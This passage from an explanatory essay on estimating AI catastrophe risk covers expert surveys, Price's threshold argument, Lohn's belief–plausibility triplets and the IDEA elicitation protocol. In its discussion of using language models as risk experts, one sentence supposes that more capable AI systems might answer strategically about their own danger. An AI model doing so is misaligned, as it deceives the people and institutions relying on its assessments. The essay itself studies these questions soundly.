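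A reader commenting on the essay objected that uncertainty also undermines its own claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they can hardly be confident about this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader also wanted policies that would work well if the risk turned out to be high.

AI Impacts' point that governments can't avoid guessing applies here. A government that accepts the earlier example's figures for the cost and effect of a delay, but rejects the delay, is acting as if the probability were below 2%. It may have other reasons for rejecting it, such as a principle against restricting people without firm evidence, but it should then state them.

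In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) puts the burden of proof on people who would ignore a risk. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday. He wrote before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, but he also considers the objection that there are no "objective" probabilities for AI.

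Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged its rubber seals. Engineers had warned against launching, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Nobody had large statistical trials to settle the disagreement. Price argues that decision makers often have only rough expert judgements, and have to work with them when doing nothing is also a choice.

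The comparison with *Challenger* supports listening to AI experts more than it supports trusting their numbers. The *Challenger* engineers knew the seals well because their company made them. Price accepts that their expertise was exceptionally clear, and that AI experts have no such direct knowledge of systems that don't yet exist.

His principle follows from the threshold formula, since C/(dL) falls as L rises. At $10 million a life, the extinction of 8 billion people is a loss of $80,000 trillion. If the $100 billion delay again removes half the risk, its threshold is then 1 in 400,000. Experts who say 0.1% and experts who say 20% should both support the delay, but someone who says 1 in 15 million, the public's median when asked for odds, should not.

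But the calculation assumes that a figure for one life still makes sense when multiplied by the number of people alive. Some people also count all future generations, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability justifies almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists is reason enough to believe. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This doesn't fully answer the critics, who doubt that those probabilities have any basis.

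Price and his critics also have different decisions in mind. Studying a possible danger takes few resources, so even a weak reason may justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with restrictions that could place a heavy burden on people. A government could follow Price's advice to investigate the risk without accepting that it has enough evidence to restrict AI.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, offers another reply on her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet. Investors can't calculate a particular company's chance of bankruptcy from how often it has gone bankrupt, but they don't dismiss the possibility as speculation. Their guesses lower the company's share price, and other people take that price seriously when they make decisions.

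Institutions already act on subjective probabilities for single events, as when traders estimate the chance that a company will go bankrupt. But a market has ways of correcting bad guesses that a survey about extinction lacks. One commenter objected that traders lose money when they are wrong, while AI researchers who answer a survey risk nothing. Traders can also learn from the many other companies that have gone bankrupt.

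### Asking separately about ignorance

Lohn thinks that one number leaves out too much, and proposes that policymakers also ask how certain the expert is that a catastrophe will happen and how certain that it won't. If the two answers add up to less than 100%, the remainder represents the expert's ignorance.

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. He writes this as the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which gives the shares of sides known to have a star, known to be blank, and unknown. He calls the first figure the Belief in a star. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, the share of sides that have a star or might have one. A person asked for a single probability might answer 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

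For a triplet [C, N, I], where C now stands for certainty of catastrophe, N for certainty of none and I for ignorance, Lohn calculates the probability as

p = C / (C + N).

An expert who says 25% could therefore mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which claims to know all there is to know, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which reflects almost no evidence either way. Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration could in theory have had the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005, and differed only in how strong they considered the case against it.

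The extra questions would help someone decide whether to pay for research. If two experts both say 25% but one admits to knowing almost nothing, new evidence should change that expert's estimate much more easily than the other's. The questions would also show whether experts disagree about the reasons to expect a catastrophe or the reasons not to expect one.

The triplet is less helpful for deciding whether to take a precaution. With [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. A 2% threshold lies between them, so the government still has to decide how to treat its ignorance. If it uses Lohn's formula, small changes in the evidence can change the result a lot. Raising N from 0.003 to 0.009 lowers the probability from 25% to 10%, although the expert remains about 99% ignorant. Other methods also give different probabilities. Someone who thinks each hidden side of the die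 is equally likely to have a star or be blank would put the probability of a star at 5/12, or 42%, instead of the formula's 1/3.

Combining several experts' triplets requires more choices. For the two experts who say 15% and 20%, the combined Belief is 32% if the rest of each answer stands for ignorance. If it stands for certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 4.2% under one common rule and 3% under another. Lohn acknowledges that this variety is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be less accurate with these questions because they have had less practice. He had not yet seen anyone use the method for AI risk. His suggestion to keep asking for a probability as well is sensible, since the triplet can't replace it.

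### Structured groups and the IDEA protocol

Some researchers divide a scenario into steps and ask a group of experts about each one, instead of asking for the probability of the whole catastrophe. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) do this for cyberattacks that use AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one attempts an attack, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does.

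In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), each expert first answers alone. The group then discusses the answers, each expert can revise their own, and the researchers combine the revised figures. For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

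In a typical question, the expert supposes that a certain programming task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably do, then estimates the chance that criminals with access to the system could write a particular type of malware. The experts answer for about five levels of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also give them past incident data and practice exercises, and have skilled forecasters question their reasoning.

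To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random and draws every figure from that expert's ranges, which keeps each person's opinions together. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each step a 10% chance of success while another gives each 50%. Their overall probabilities are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. Averaging the experts at each step first would instead give 30% × 30%, or 9%. The method in effect averages the experts' overall probabilities, so a few very high estimates can dominate the result.

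One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know enough about both AI and cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues have therefore also tried using language models as experts. The models' estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. In a separate check of human judgment, the researchers secretly falsified three of twelve estimates before sending them to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, in a field with many past incidents.

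Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) record more doubts in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. The co-authors include Murray and Lohn, who develop these methods themselves. One doubt is that researchers rely on expert opinion partly to make up for AI tests that don't measure real-world risk. If the tests are poor, the experts have little to base their estimates on, and careful discussion can't supply the missing data.

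Using language models as experts could also be circular, because researchers would be asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are. More capable systems might answer strategically. Kauk's results give another reason for caution, since a panel of simulated experts could agree closely just because the models learned from the same texts.

The workshop participants also had no good way to check the models, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened. Most models treat their quantities as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. They cover only some of the ways a disaster could occur, so Jackson and colleagues warn that many of the models' results may be lower limits on the risk. A government that compared such a result with its threshold could wrongly decide that a precaution wasn't worth the cost.

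Jackson and colleagues think these models are more promising for comparing precautions. Two models might give very different figures for yearly damage but still rank three safeguards in the same order. This can happen because a measure's expected benefit per dollar under the threshold formula is pdL/C, and p and L are the same for every measure against the same disaster. The ranking therefore depends only on d/C. Experts who put p at 0.1% and 20% can agree on which safeguard to pay for first if they agree on what each one costs and achieves. They would still need to settle p to decide how many safeguards to fund.
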